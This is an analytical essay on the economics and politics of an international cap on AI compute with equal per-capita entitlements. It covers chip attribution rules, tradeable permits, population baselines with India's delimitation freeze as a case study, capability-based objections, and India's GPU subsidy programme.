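If supply were capped at the present stock and would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year, China would have more compute with the treaty than without it for about seven months, and India for about two and a half years. If supply would otherwise have doubled each year, these periods would lengthen to about nine months and three and a half years.

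In practice, India would gain less than this because it would still have to buy the chips. Filling its entitlement would take another 3.2 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $81 billion at the $25,000 per H100 in Epoch AI's table. That is more than the $67.5 billion that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have announced for AI and cloud infrastructure in India, according to ABP Live. India would also need enough electricity and staff to run the chips.

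Countries' shares would also change without a cap. If the United States kept taking 78% of new chips, most other countries' shares would shrink, and they would have less to lose from a cap. But several governments expect much larger shares than that. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 5 in India and 2.5 in Brazil, and assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11% of the world's compute by the end of the decade. These countries have about 70% of the world's people, so a cap at today's level would give them 14 million H100-equivalents. Without a cap, an 11% share would be 22 million once the world's stock reached ten times today's, which would take about two and a half years at the recent rate of growth.

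The announced projects would change the order of winners and losers. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, roughly what data centres need now, Brazil's 2.5 gigawatts would power 2.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly five times its entitlement, and the UAE's 5 gigawatts would power about 180 times its entitlement. Many of these projects may never be finished, and Europe 2031 describes them as riskier than projects in Europe or the United States. Still, a government that has just promised voters or investors a giant data centre is unlikely to think of its country as having little compute.

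A fixed cap is also the least favorable case for India. If governments multiplied the cap by 2.6 each year, every entitlement would grow as fast as the uncapped stock, and India would keep its advantage indefinitely. But such a cap would hardly slow AI down. These comparisons leave out any benefit from reduced danger, which would have to be weighed separately.

### Whose chips count

The attribution rule doesn't change a country's entitlement. It changes how much compute counts against it.

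ChinaTalk believes that the data centres in Johor, Malaysia, have mostly Chinese tenants. Two of the three largest belong to DayOne, which gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Bain Capital, an American investment firm, backs the company that runs the third. A rule based on location would count all three sites against Malaysia's share, while a rule based on use would count them mostly against China's. A rule based on ownership would have to specify whether it meant ownership of the building or of the chips inside.

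Epoch AI separately estimates where chips are, who owns them and who uses them. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. xAI owned roughly another 3%. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that China rents about a fifth of its compute abroad. If the 10% of the world's compute inside China is the other four-fifths, China uses about 12.5% of the world total.

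| Rule | US share | US break-even cap | China's share | China's break-even cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 72% | 17 | 10% | 0.58 |
| Ownership | at least 74% | at least 17.6 | just over 5% | 0.3 |
| Use | no estimate | – | about 12.5% | 0.73 |

The American figure hardly changes whether compute is counted by location or by owner. The large American companies often build data centres abroad, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, but they have so much compute at home that including the foreign sites makes little difference. Counting by user instead would mostly shift compute from one American company to another, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from American cloud companies.

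Whether the treaty is worth signing for China could depend on how chips are counted. Under a cap at half the present stock, China would be entitled to 1.72 million H100-equivalents. Its companies legally own a little over 1 million, so it would have room to grow if chips were counted by ownership. It would have to cut back if they were counted by location (2.0 million), and cut back more if they were counted by use (2.5 million). Adding the smuggled chips to the ownership count would raise it to about 1.7 million and leave almost no room to grow, so China would have a reason not to declare them.

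The estimate for use is the least certain. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reported that two independent calculations, one from the supply of chips and one from what China's AI models need, both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones, which would be 14% of the world's 20 million. But the outlet says its figure is reliable only to within a factor of ten. It thought at the time that more than a third of China's compute was rented. In November, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put the share at two-fifths, shortly before a new model lowered the estimate to a fifth. If two-fifths were rented, China's break-even cap under a use rule would be almost 1.

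Small countries that host data centres would prefer almost any rule to one that counts chips by location. Singapore, however, would do badly under a rule that counts them by ownership. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that American authorities are investigating, keeps its chips outside Singapore, in Malaysia and elsewhere. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 of them, according to a press report that Epoch AI quotes. Even if each were only as powerful as an H100, together they would use six times Singapore's entitlement.

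A country's share of compute use depends on whether use is counted by customer or by laboratory. India has about 10% of ChatGPT's users, according to Mint, though much of the computing for them happens abroad. If a treaty counted computing against the final customer's country, India's share could be several times its 1.6%. A cap on training would more sensibly count each run against the laboratory that carries it out, since a model's future users may live anywhere and don't decide its size. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also counts by laboratory, estimating how much compute the leading developers use, whoever owns it.

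None of the rules would be easy to apply. Some data centres belong partly to outside investors, and Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, without the strict legal tests a treaty would need. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location doesn't show who uses it. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare the steps in AI production that companies based in a country control with those that take place on its territory. Switzerland holds nine positions in the supply chain through its companies but only one through its territory, while Vietnam holds one through its companies and four through its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither connection alone shows that the government is in control.

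The November 2026 American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies is a working example of attribution by use. It counts a customer as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese, and it treats a data centre operator that won't answer questions about its customers as a possible violator. The rule has a gap, because a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia.

Companies would adapt to whichever rule governments chose. Under a location rule, American companies could build in India or Nigeria and use those countries' spare entitlements, which would give the host governments bargaining power. Under an ownership rule, they could move their legal headquarters, and under a use rule, they could rent compute through an intermediary. A location rule is probably the easiest to enforce because data centres are harder to move than headquarters or rental contracts and inspectors can visit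 them, though it would treat Malaysia harshly.

### What the United States might pay

If entitlements were tradeable, the United States could buy more of them instead of switching off chips. With a cap at the present world stock, it would have 14.4 million H100-equivalents but entitlements for 0.84 million, so it would need to buy entitlements for nearly 13.6 million more.

The yearly bill depends on the scarcity rent, which nobody can observe because there is no cap. Suppose it equals the yearly cost of the hardware, which is $5,000 per H100-equivalent if an H100 costs $25,000 and lasts five years. The United States would then pay about $68 billion a year, or roughly $195 per American. If they sold all of their unused entitlements, India would receive $16 billion a year and China $7 billion. Each person's entitlement would be worth about $12 a year, whatever their country.

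| Assumed scarcity rent per H100-equivalent | American payment per year |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $14 billion |
| $5,000 | $68 billion |
| $25,000 | $339 billion |

The rent would probably start near the bottom of this range, or below it. A cap at the present stock would not reduce anyone's compute on the first day, so permission would be worth little. After a year, companies would want perhaps 2.6 times as much compute as the cap allowed, and they would bid against each other for it. The United States could therefore pay more every year for the same amount. Posner and Sunstein expected equal shares of emissions to cost the country hundreds of billions of dollars. The payment for compute would reach that level only at the highest assumed rent.

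A deeper cap would limit how much the United States could buy at any price. If governments halved the world's stock and every country ended up with half of what it has now, the United States would buy permission for about 6.8 million H100-equivalents, half as much as before. But scarcer permissions would cost more, and at a yearly rent of $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the United States would pay about $170 billion a year.

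These calculations also assume that everyone is willing to sell. If China kept its unused entitlement of 1.4 million, whether to install more chips or to deny it to the United States, the United States would have to shut down about a tenth of its computing, however much it offered to pay. If India kept its entitlement too, the total loss would be about a third.

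## Whose population, counted when

The gains and losses given so far use 2025 populations. The United Nations projects that China's share of the world's people will fall by almost two-thirds by 2100 and that Africa's will double. A treaty that lasts for decades therefore has to specify which year's population it uses, and whether children count.

### Proposals from the climate debate

The philosopher Dale Jamieson proposed in 2001 that everyone should have the same right to emit greenhouse gases, but that each country's total should depend on its population in 1990, so that a country couldn't get more permits by increasing its population. The year was also a familiar reference point, because the 1992 UN climate convention measures emissions against it.

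Shares based on the populations of a fixed past year become less equal per person as time passes. If governments used 1990 populations in 2050, China would have more than three times as much compute per person as Nigeria. Nigerians would have to share an amount calculated for a much smaller population, though those born after 1990 have as good a claim as anyone else.

Peter Singer noticed a related problem in *One World*. A young country keeps growing for decades even if its people start having small families, because so many of them have yet to become parents. Indian women now have 1.9 children each on average, too few to replace the population in the long run, but the UN still expects India's population to grow until the early 2060s, according to DNA's *World Population Day* (2026). Singer suggested using the UN's forecast of each country's population at some future date. A country would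 then have more permits per person if it grew less than forecast, and fewer if it grew more.

The energy economist Michael Grubb suggested around 1990 that only adults should count. A birth would then add nothing to a country's share for many years, so governments would have little reason to encourage births. However, this leaves out children, who have the same claim as adults if the claim comes from being a person.

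A treaty could instead use current populations and update them every five or ten years. This fits the principle of equal shares best, since it counts everyone alive and no one else, but it is also most open to the complaint that it rewards population growth. Aubrey Meyer's plan for moving gradually to equal shares allows a compromise. In its model, negotiators can choose a cut-off year between 2000 and 2050, after which population growth earns no more permits.

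Jamieson, Singer and Grubb all wanted to avoid rewarding population growth, which makes sense for emissions because more people usually burn more fuel. But one more person doesn't make a training run more dangerous, so limiting the risks of compute gives no reason to discourage births. That removes much of the case for using an old baseline year, although a treaty's drafters would still have to guard against governments trying to gain from the rules.

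### Shares from 1990 to 2100

The UN still lists its 2024 projections as the latest edition. The table shows each place's share of world population, using the UN's middle scenario for future years. The last column covers only people aged 15 and over, because published age figures usually split at 15 rather than 18. Its figures are approximate, calculated from rounded age groups.

| | 1990 | 2025 | 2050 | 2100 | 2025, aged 15 and over |
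|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 22% | 17% | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| India | 16% | 18% | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| United States | 4.7% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Nigeria | 1.8% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| Africa | 12% | 19% | 26% | 37% | 15% |

China's population is projected to fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, as AP reported in *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). Africa's is projected to grow from 1.55 billion in 2025 to 3.81 billion in 2100, according to figures in Мой ГОРОД's *Население Земли приблизится к 10 миллиардам*.

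Under a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents, each percentage point of world population is worth 200,000 of them. At a scarcity rent of $5,000 per H100-equivalent per year, the middle of the range assumed earlier, that is $1 billion a year. Moving the population baseline from 1990 to 2050 would cost China roughly $9 billion a year and give Africa almost $14 billion.

The population year used could also decide whether China gains or loses from the cap. China has about 2.0 million H100-equivalents on its territory. Its entitlement would be about 4.3 million using 1990 populations and 2.6 million using populations projected for 2050, but only 1.2 million using populations projected for 2100.

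The year matters less for India and the United States. India's share stays between 15% and 18% whichever year governments choose, and the American share hardly changes.

The best year for other countries would depend on how old their populations are. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) lists Germany, Japan and Russia, as well as China, among 63 countries and areas where population has already peaked, and these would generally do best with an early year. Another 126, including Indonesia and Pakistan, should still be growing in 2054, and nine of those will have doubled their populations in thirty years. The Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the nine, would grow from 113 million people in 2025 to 218 million in 2050.

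Counting only adults has much the same effect as choosing an earlier year. About 85% of people in China are 15 or over, compared with 77% in India, according to rounded UN Population Fund figures in Pravda.Ru's *India's population to hit 1.7 billion before peaking in 40 years* (2026). In Nigeria the share is about 59%. At the same rent, leaving out under-15s would cost Nigeria about $600 million a year and give China about $2 billion more. A minimum age of 18 would widen the gap.

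Singer's option depends on forecasts that may turn out badly wrong. In the 2012 edition of its population forecasts, the UN expected Nigeria to have more than 900 million people in 2100, but it now expects about 477 million. A treaty that had fixed Nigeria's share on the earlier forecast would have given the country permissions for over 400 million more people than the UN now expects.

Forecasts can also be wrong within a few years. The UN's 2024 edition projected about 1.05 million births in Türkiye for 2026, but the country registered 895,374 in 2025, according to Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı* (2026). Governments would also have a reason to lobby the UN's demographers, because their assumptions about birth rates would be worth money. Updating the population figures regularly avoids most of these problems, because it requires only an estimate of how many people are alive.

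### What one more birth would earn

If governments update the shares, a country gains a little compute for each person it adds. With C for the cap, P for the country's population and W for the world's, one more person adds approximately

(C / W) × (1 − P / W)

The second factor accounts for the newcomer also adding to the world's population, which slightly reduces the compute the country receives for each of its other residents. This matters most for very populous countries.

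The world had 8.23 billion people in 2025, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). At the cap and rent used earlier, one more Nigerian would add about $12 a year to Nigeria's entitlement, and one more Indian about $10 to India's.

Raising a child costs far more than the extra entitlement would be worth. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income couple would spend $233,610 raising a child born in 2015 to age 18, or about $13,000 a year. In China, the YuWa Population Research Institute put the cost at 538,000 yuan in 2024 (about $75,000, or $4,100 a year). The extra entitlement would cover about a four-hundredth of the Chinese figure.

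Any money a country earned under the treaty for an additional child would go to its government, so parents might not receive it. China already pays parents 3,600 yuan a year (about $500) for each child under three, roughly fifty times what another child would earn the country under the treaty. Its fertility rate is still about one child per woman.

The result is less clear for the governments of very poor countries, which spend little on each child. The World Bank and UNESCO estimate that low-income countries spent about $55 per child on education in 2022. At a rent of $25,000, the top of the range assumed earlier, one more person would earn such a country about $60 a year. That would cover a child's schooling, but not healthcare or the food and clothing that the family pays for.

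The payment depends on the total value of the permissions divided by the world's population. For a birth in China to bring in $4,100 a year, the permissions would have to be worth about $41 trillion a year, around a third of what the world now produces. The worry about births would deserve another look if AI ever made compute that valuable, but not at any price likely in a treaty's first years.

Counting only adults would weaken this small incentive. Suppose a person lives to 65 and a government discounts future money at 5% a year. A payment of $12 a year from birth is worth about $230 today, while the same payment starting at 15 is worth about $105. But it seems wrong to leave out nearly two-fifths of Africa's people to reduce an incentive that was already too weak to matter.

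Updated shares also reward countries for taking in migrants, if the treaty counts people where they live. The country a migrant leaves loses about as much as the new one gains. The sum is again around $12 a year per migrant, far too little to drive immigration policy.

### Inventing people

A government that can't afford to raise more people might still overstate its population. Adding a million false names to its census would cost almost nothing and bring in about $12 million a year, so false counts are a much more serious problem than extra births.

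Nigeria's censuses have been disputed because they decide who gets money and power. The government discarded a 1962 census after regional politicians inflated the figures, and many people disbelieved the replacement, which found 55.7 million people in 1963. It also threw out the next count, in 1973. The 1991 census found about 89 million people, at least 20 million fewer than most estimates.

Nigeria's last census, in 2006, counted 140 million people. It gave the northern state of Kano 9.4 million and Lagos, which contains the country's largest city, only 9.0 million. The Lagos state government claimed 17.5 million from its own count. These figures affect how much federal revenue each state gets, because population has a 30% weight in the formula for sharing it among the states. The head of the National Population Commission lost his job soon after saying in 2013 that Nigeria had not held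 a credible census since 1816.

The UN's current figure of 238 million is a projection from these counts and from surveys. If it is 10% too high or too low, a compute treaty would overpay or underpay Nigeria by about $280 million a year.

Papua New Guinea's population is even less certain in proportion to its size. Official estimates put it at around 9.4 million in 2022. That year, newspapers reported that an unpublished UN study using satellite images had estimated about 17 million. The government later estimated 11.8 million. At $12 a head, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates is worth over $90 million a year.

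Population figures for larger countries are uncertain too. India, the world's most populous country, postponed its 2021 census because of the pandemic, and DNA expects results from the new one in early 2027. Until then, estimates start from the 2011 count. Yi Fuxian, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that China had about 1.28 billion people in 2020, not the 1.41 billion in its census, partly because local officials exaggerated numbers to get more funding. The UN's estimates stay close to the official count. If Yi were right, China would receive about $1.3 billion a year for an overcount of roughly 130 million people.

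*The Federalist* No. 54, usually attributed to James Madison, defended using the same population figures to divide both seats in Congress and certain taxes among the states. A state that exaggerated its population to win seats would also owe more tax. A compute treaty could likewise charge each member for inspections according to its population. But to remove the temptation to exaggerate, the charge would have to be nearly as large as the value of the entitlement, and members would then gain very little from the scheme.

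A more practical treaty would use UN estimates instead of each government's own figures, and check them against satellite images, school enrolment and sample recounts by outsiders. It could also limit how much a country's share may change in one update, so that a sudden jump in its census wouldn't immediately raise its share by much. UN demographers still rely heavily on governments for data, so these measures would reduce cheating but not end it.

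Using populations from a fixed past year avoids repeated disputes over new counts, but governments could still dispute the original figures. Nigeria's figure for 1990, for instance, would depend heavily on its 1991 census, which was surprisingly low. Once governments had accepted the figures, no later census could change any country's share.

### India's frozen seats

India has used a fixed baseline year for half a century. Its constitution originally required Parliament to redistribute seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, among the states after every census. The political analyst Tushar Gupta, quoted in *Delimitation in India* (Rai, 2026), sums up the principle as "one person, one vote, one value". The house had 494 seats after the first redistribution in 1952, 522 after the second in 1963 and 543 after the third in 1973 (*Delimitation reset to redraw India’s electoral contours*, Hindustan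 Times, 2026).

By then the national government was pressing the states to bring down birth rates. Under the constitution, a state that did so would lose seats to states that did not. In 1976 Parliament removed this penalty by amending the constitution to freeze each state's share of seats at the level set by the 1971 census, initially until 2000. Indira Gandhi was ruling under emergency powers at the time, and her government's population programme included mass forced sterilisation.

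In 2001 Parliament extended the freeze until 2026, again so that states could slow their population growth without losing influence. Parliament let officials use the 2001 census to redraw constituencies within each state (National Herald, *Delimitation explainer*, 2026), but each state kept the same number of seats.

It is hard to say whether the freeze helped lower birth rates. They fell sooner in the south, but the northern states had the same protection and kept growing fast. In 1971 the Hindi-speaking states of the north and centre had 1.64 times as many people as the five southern states. The ratio was 2.17 in 2011 and should reach 2.63 by 2036, according to official projections in Hindustan Times' *What will 2051 look like in terms of population?*. The Hindi-speaking states still have only 1.7 times as many seats. A southerner therefore had about 27% more representation than someone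 in the Hindi belt in 2011, and will have over 50% more in 2036 if the allocation of seats doesn't change.

Narendra Modi's government tried to end the freeze in April 2026. Its bill would have enlarged the Lok Sabha to as many as 850 seats and distributed them according to the latest published census. The Indian Express' *Women’s quota* (2026) reports that the law minister argued the freeze had served an important purpose, but that growth, migration and urbanization had since made constituencies very unequal. The same package would have brought in a long-delayed law reserving a third of seats for women.

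National Herald, a newspaper linked to the opposition Congress party, estimated that the south would go from 129 seats to between 163 and 190. In a house of 850, that would still reduce the south's share from 24% to between 19% and 22%. Southern states replied that they shouldn't lose out for having slowed their population growth, an argument that Hindustan Times' *The population politics behind the 1976 freeze* (2026) traces to the original decision. On 17 April, the bill received 298 votes in favour and 230 against, 54 short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

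In late November the government returned with a bill that does the opposite, keeping each state's share of seats frozen on 1971 population figures until 2051 and giving every state 50% more seats. The Lok Sabha passed it on 1 December by 363 votes to 166 (NDTV Profit, *850-Seat Parliament A Step Closer As Delimitation Bill Crosses Lok Sabha Hurdle*, 2026), and the upper house passed it two days later by 177 to 65. Mint's *Rajya Sabha passes Delimitation Bill with 177 votes in favour* (2026) reports that the DMK, a party from the southern state of Tamil Nadu, voted for it after getting written guarantees that the state would keep its 7.18% of seats and that the 1971 baseline would stay for another 25 years.

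The bill can't become law until at least 14 of the 28 state legislatures ratify it and the president then signs it, according to IANS's *Rajya Sabha asks states to ratify constitution 132nd Amendment Bill 2026* (2026). Outlook India's *Delimitation Bills Passed By Parliament, But Implementation Is Still Far Off* (2026) adds that the states have no deadline. If enough of them ratify it, a measure that Parliament first adopted for about 25 years will have lasted 75.

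A compute treaty that started with a fixed year might follow the same course. China would be in Tamil Nadu's position, because its birth rate fell early and its share would shrink with every update. It could make the same complaint about being punished for success, though with less justification, since no compute treaty asked it to have fewer children. But it could in practice block updates, because the treaty would hardly be worth having if China left. Governments that want updated shares should therefore write the updates into the treaty at the start, while every country is still bargaining over what it will get.

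India's politicians could also make the deal easier by adding seats, so that every state gained some. That option might not be available under a compute cap, because adding compute could defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to limit it. A small increase would still be enough to keep China from losing any compute it had been promised. China's share of world population should fall from 17.2% in 2025 to about 13% in 2050, so a cap that grew by 1.1% a year would keep its entitlement at 3.44 million H100-equivalents throughout. If the cap stayed fixed or fell, every update would reduce China's entitlement.

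## What countries can do with equal amounts of compute

Countries with equal compute entitlements per person may benefit from them very differently, because training useful models also depends on reliable power, experienced engineers and plenty of data. A country where the electricity fails every afternoon may not be able to use its share at all.

### Sen and Dworkin

The economist Amartya Sen made the general form of this objection in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?". People differ in how well they can use goods to do what they want. In an example he used later, a bicycle gets one person to work but is useless to someone who can't ride it. Sen concluded that egalitarians should compare what people are able to do, which he called their capabilities, rather than what they own.

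He also objected to maximising total well-being. Suppose a disabled man gets half as much well-being from each dollar as his neighbour does. The rule would give him less money than his neighbour, adding to the disadvantage he already has from his disability.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended equal resources in 1981. He imagined shipwreck survivors auctioning everything on an empty island, each bidding with the same number of clamshells. In his view, the division is fair when nobody would swap their bundle for anyone else's. If one survivor likes fine claret and ends up less satisfied than the rest, the others owe him no compensation.

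Dworkin counted health and talent, but not a taste for claret, among a person's resources. A blind islander with an equal share of the land therefore still has less than an equal share of resources overall. To set the compensation, Dworkin asked how much insurance against blindness people would buy if they all had the same money and faced the same risk.

Neither Sen's theory nor Dworkin's supports equalizing compute alone. Sen would ask what people in each country can do with it. Dworkin would ask what else they have, as Caney does with emissions, and whether their disadvantages come from bad luck or their own choices. The distinction between luck and choice works poorly for countries. If a government spent its grid budget on stadiums, most of the people without electricity had no say in that decision, and some weren't born yet.

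### Two countries and 200 units

Sen's point about differences between people can also apply to countries, which differ in conversion capacity, the benefit they get from a unit of compute. Two more invented countries, Elden and Farrow, have equal populations and 200 units of compute between them. Elden gets one unit of benefit from each unit of compute. Farrow gets a quarter of a unit because it has a weak grid and few engineers.

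| Rule | Elden's compute | Farrow's compute | Elden's benefit | Farrow's benefit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Equal benefit | 40 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Largest total | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

If x is Elden's compute, equal benefits require x = 0.25 × (200 − x), so Elden gets 40 units and Farrow gets 160. Compared with equal shares of compute, Farrow's benefit rises by 15 and Elden's falls by 60. Maximizing the total benefit would give all the compute to Elden. Like the disabled man in Sen's example, Farrow would then be worse off in two ways, because it benefits less from a given amount of compute and would also receive less of it.

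The table assumes constant returns, so the hundredth unit of compute does as much good as the first. Real returns probably diminish, at least for a single model. Bornstein and Bedi write a model's loss, a measure of its errors, as 1/xᵏ, where x is the number of operations. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper on language models they cite, found that k is about 0.05 for training compute, so doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 3%. But small reductions in loss have sometimes made models much more useful, so this curve doesn't show how much a country would benefit from more compute.

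If benefit instead grows with the square root of compute, a country needs four times as much compute to get twice the benefit. Elden still gets four times as much benefit as Farrow from any given amount of compute.

| Rule | Elden's compute | Farrow's compute | Elden's benefit | Farrow's benefit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute | 100 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Equal benefit | 12 | 188 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
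| Largest total | 188 | 12 | 13.7 | 0.9 | 14.6 |

Farrow now gets some compute even under the rule that maximises the total benefit, because its first few units do more good than Elden's last few. Equal shares achieve 86% of the largest possible total, compared with 63% under constant returns. But equalising benefits requires an even more unequal division of compute than before.

Returns to compute can also increase if a model is useless below a certain size. If a useful model takes 150 units to train, two countries with 100 units each cannot train one separately, and they would do better to pool their shares and both use the result. Singapore would have this problem. Under a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents, its share would be about 14,000, and a single training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than two years on those chips at full speed. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026)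 ranks Singapore and Switzerland highest in the world for AI researchers and developers per person.

The minimum size depends on whether a country wants to compete with the leading companies or is content with last year's model, which takes much less compute. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites projections that the most advanced models of late 2027 will cost $1 billion to $3 billion each. It also estimates that in 2026 a developer could match a 2023 model for less than $10 million, even if the original training run cost several times as much.

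### Power and skills

Nobody has measured conversion rates for real countries, but electricity supply is clearly one limit on them. Nigeria's entitlement of 580,000 H100-equivalents would need 580 megawatts of continuous power at one kilowatt each, or about one gigawatt at the average implied by Stanford HAI's world totals (29.6 gigawatts of AI data centres for 17.1 million H100-equivalents). Nigeria's grid usually delivers four to five gigawatts in total, so the data centres would take roughly an eighth to a quarter of it. India's entitlement would use only around 1% of its generating capacity.

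Water and pollution reduce the net benefit too. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 1,024 graphics processing units (GPUs, which include the H100) would use 34.3 million litres of water a year in the United Arab Emirates, one of the driest countries in the world. It compares 15 possible sites and finds Dhaka in Bangladesh the most vulnerable. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that a region with a weak grid, little water or poor connections will struggle to run AI however good its software is.

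Middle-income countries seem better placed. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examines what Brazil and Mexico would need to train their own models. Every setup it covers uses well under 50,000 GPUs and could run on the power supply of an ordinary industrial site. Whether the countries can afford the training depends on how efficient the hardware is, and the national grid becomes a problem only if the clusters grow much larger.

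Countries also differ in how much AI they already use. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the Global South. The figure was 64% in the UAE but 28% in the United States, which has most of the world's chips. The gap is wider among businesses. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) estimates that high-income countries bought 84% of American exports of cloud computing in 2023, lower-middle-income countries 2%, and low-income countries close to nothing. These purchases reflect what companies can afford as well as what they could do with the computing.

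The gap between population and present use is clearest in Africa. According to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), Shikoh Gitau, founder of the Kenyan technology company Qhala, told a summit session in February 2026 that the continent needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5% of that. About 285 GPUs running all year would supply the full 2.5 million hours. Africa's per-capita entitlement would be 3.8 million H100-equivalents, or some 33 billion hours a year, about 13,000 times the stated need. Gitau's figure surely leaves out many uses that people would find if compute were plentiful, but it would have to be too low by a factor of thousands for African users to fill the entitlement soon.

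Gitau also described a "Nigerian paradox". Nigeria ranks highest in Africa on her index of demand for compute, but its power supply and institutions make it a hard place to invest.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that compute comes before every other barrier, because no amount of training or reform lets a country build a large model without chips. In *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, Gill and Dhar, the UN's technology envoy and the head of an American foundation, imagine two equally skilled engineers working on the same crop forecasts. The one in London can try a new version every half hour, while the one in Lagos waits days between attempts. On this view, a low conversion rate results partly from having had too little compute, because people learn to use GPUs by using them, and an engineer who waits days for each result learns slowly. But Gill and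 Dhar also say that hardware alone won't solve the problem.

The available figures don't show which comes first. Rich countries tend to have reliable electricity, more engineers, more chips and more customers for AI, so comparing them with poor countries can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

### Cheap electricity and distrust

Lokshin (2026) tries to separate some of these causes with a model in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, which the World Bank published in July 2026. He asks whether developing countries with cheap energy could sell computing to the rest of the world. He estimates the cost of producing compute in each of 85 countries from the prices of electricity, hardware and buildings, then adds a penalty for network delay and a premium for distrust between the buyer's country and the seller's.

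Production costs differ by only 12–20% across countries, because hardware makes up about 90% of the cost and sells at about the same price everywhere. The cheapest potential producer is Kyrgyzstan, which has five megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries, though they rank only in the middle on cost.

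Other costs can easily outweigh differences this small. If a local company's cost of capital is ten percentage points above that of a big Western cloud provider, each GPU-hour costs 29 cents more. That is about four times the gap in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Once Lokshin accounts for buyers' distrust, developing countries lose nearly all their potential sales to rich ones. He concludes that the main obstacle is institutional credibility, meaning whether buyers believe that a country will enforce its data rules, keep its regulations stable and honour power contracts. It also includes whether the country's politics suit them.

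Lokshin calibrated this model by choosing its numbers to fit available data, then worked out the consequences. He didn't measure how much more computing a country sold after it reformed its courts. The model's conclusion about distrust depends on how well he measured the distrust premium, which is one of its inputs. The model is also about exports. A country that foreign banks would never trust with their data might still use its own chips well in its hospitals.

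Distrust should matter less for training than for serving users, because training can take place far from the customer, while finished models have to answer quickly. Lokshin treats training as tradable worldwide. Under a compute cap with a scarcity rent of $5,000 a year per H100, permission to run one of these chips would be worth about 57 cents an hour, roughly twice the financing penalty. If a treaty let countries use their permissions only on their own territory, companies would have a new reason to build data centers in Kyrgyzstan.

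### India's GPU programme

India already subsidizes compute on a small scale. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion). Private cloud companies buy the GPUs, and the government pays part of the bill when approved startups, researchers and public bodies use them.

The supply side went well. According to a government reply to the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025), companies offered 14,517 GPUs against a target of 10,000, at an average of ₹115 an hour. The same reply said the state would cover up to 40% of a user's costs. By February 2026, the government's press office, PIB, was advertising more than 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 an hour, well under a dollar. That price is a little misleading because it is close to the bids for weaker chips. The lowest bids for an H100 were about twice as high, according to the independent website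 veda.ng.

Users were slower to arrive. In Mint's *Homegrown cloud firms surge on AI infrastructure boom*, the chief executive of Yotta, which supplied about half the programme's GPUs at the time, said uptake had been limited despite the subsidy. TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* reported in March 2026 that users had taken up only a fifth of the GPUs. According to a letter to the providers, reported by the Economic Times and relayed by veda.ng, companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, the programme had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and the users were running 7,418.

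The programme had therefore not assigned about 80% of the idle GPUs to anyone. The other 20% were allocated to users who weren't using them. At most about a fifth of the idle GPUs, then, could have been idle because Indians received them and didn't know what to do with them. These figures don't show whether the rest went unassigned because too few people applied or because officials took too long to approve applications.

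People close to the programme disagree about the cause. *IndiaAI Mission runs into challenges in building indigenous technology* (Aryan, 2025) quotes an official who blames a shortage of large research projects. Four startups building language models had taken 8,000–9,000 GPUs between them, and nobody else was using many. TelecomLive blames slow deployment, slow allocation and customers' lack of money. IndiaAI was also short of money. By February 2026, it had received less than 4% of its five-year budget, according to veda.ng. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee complained about unrealistic budgets and late payments.

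*India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) reports more specific complaints from users. A consultant says that a seven-day limit on leases makes it risky to start adapting a model. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, mentions breakdowns at a public supercomputer, a shortage of leading researchers and too many chips unsuited to large training runs. He adds that "50,000 H100s will not save you" without enough text in Indian languages.

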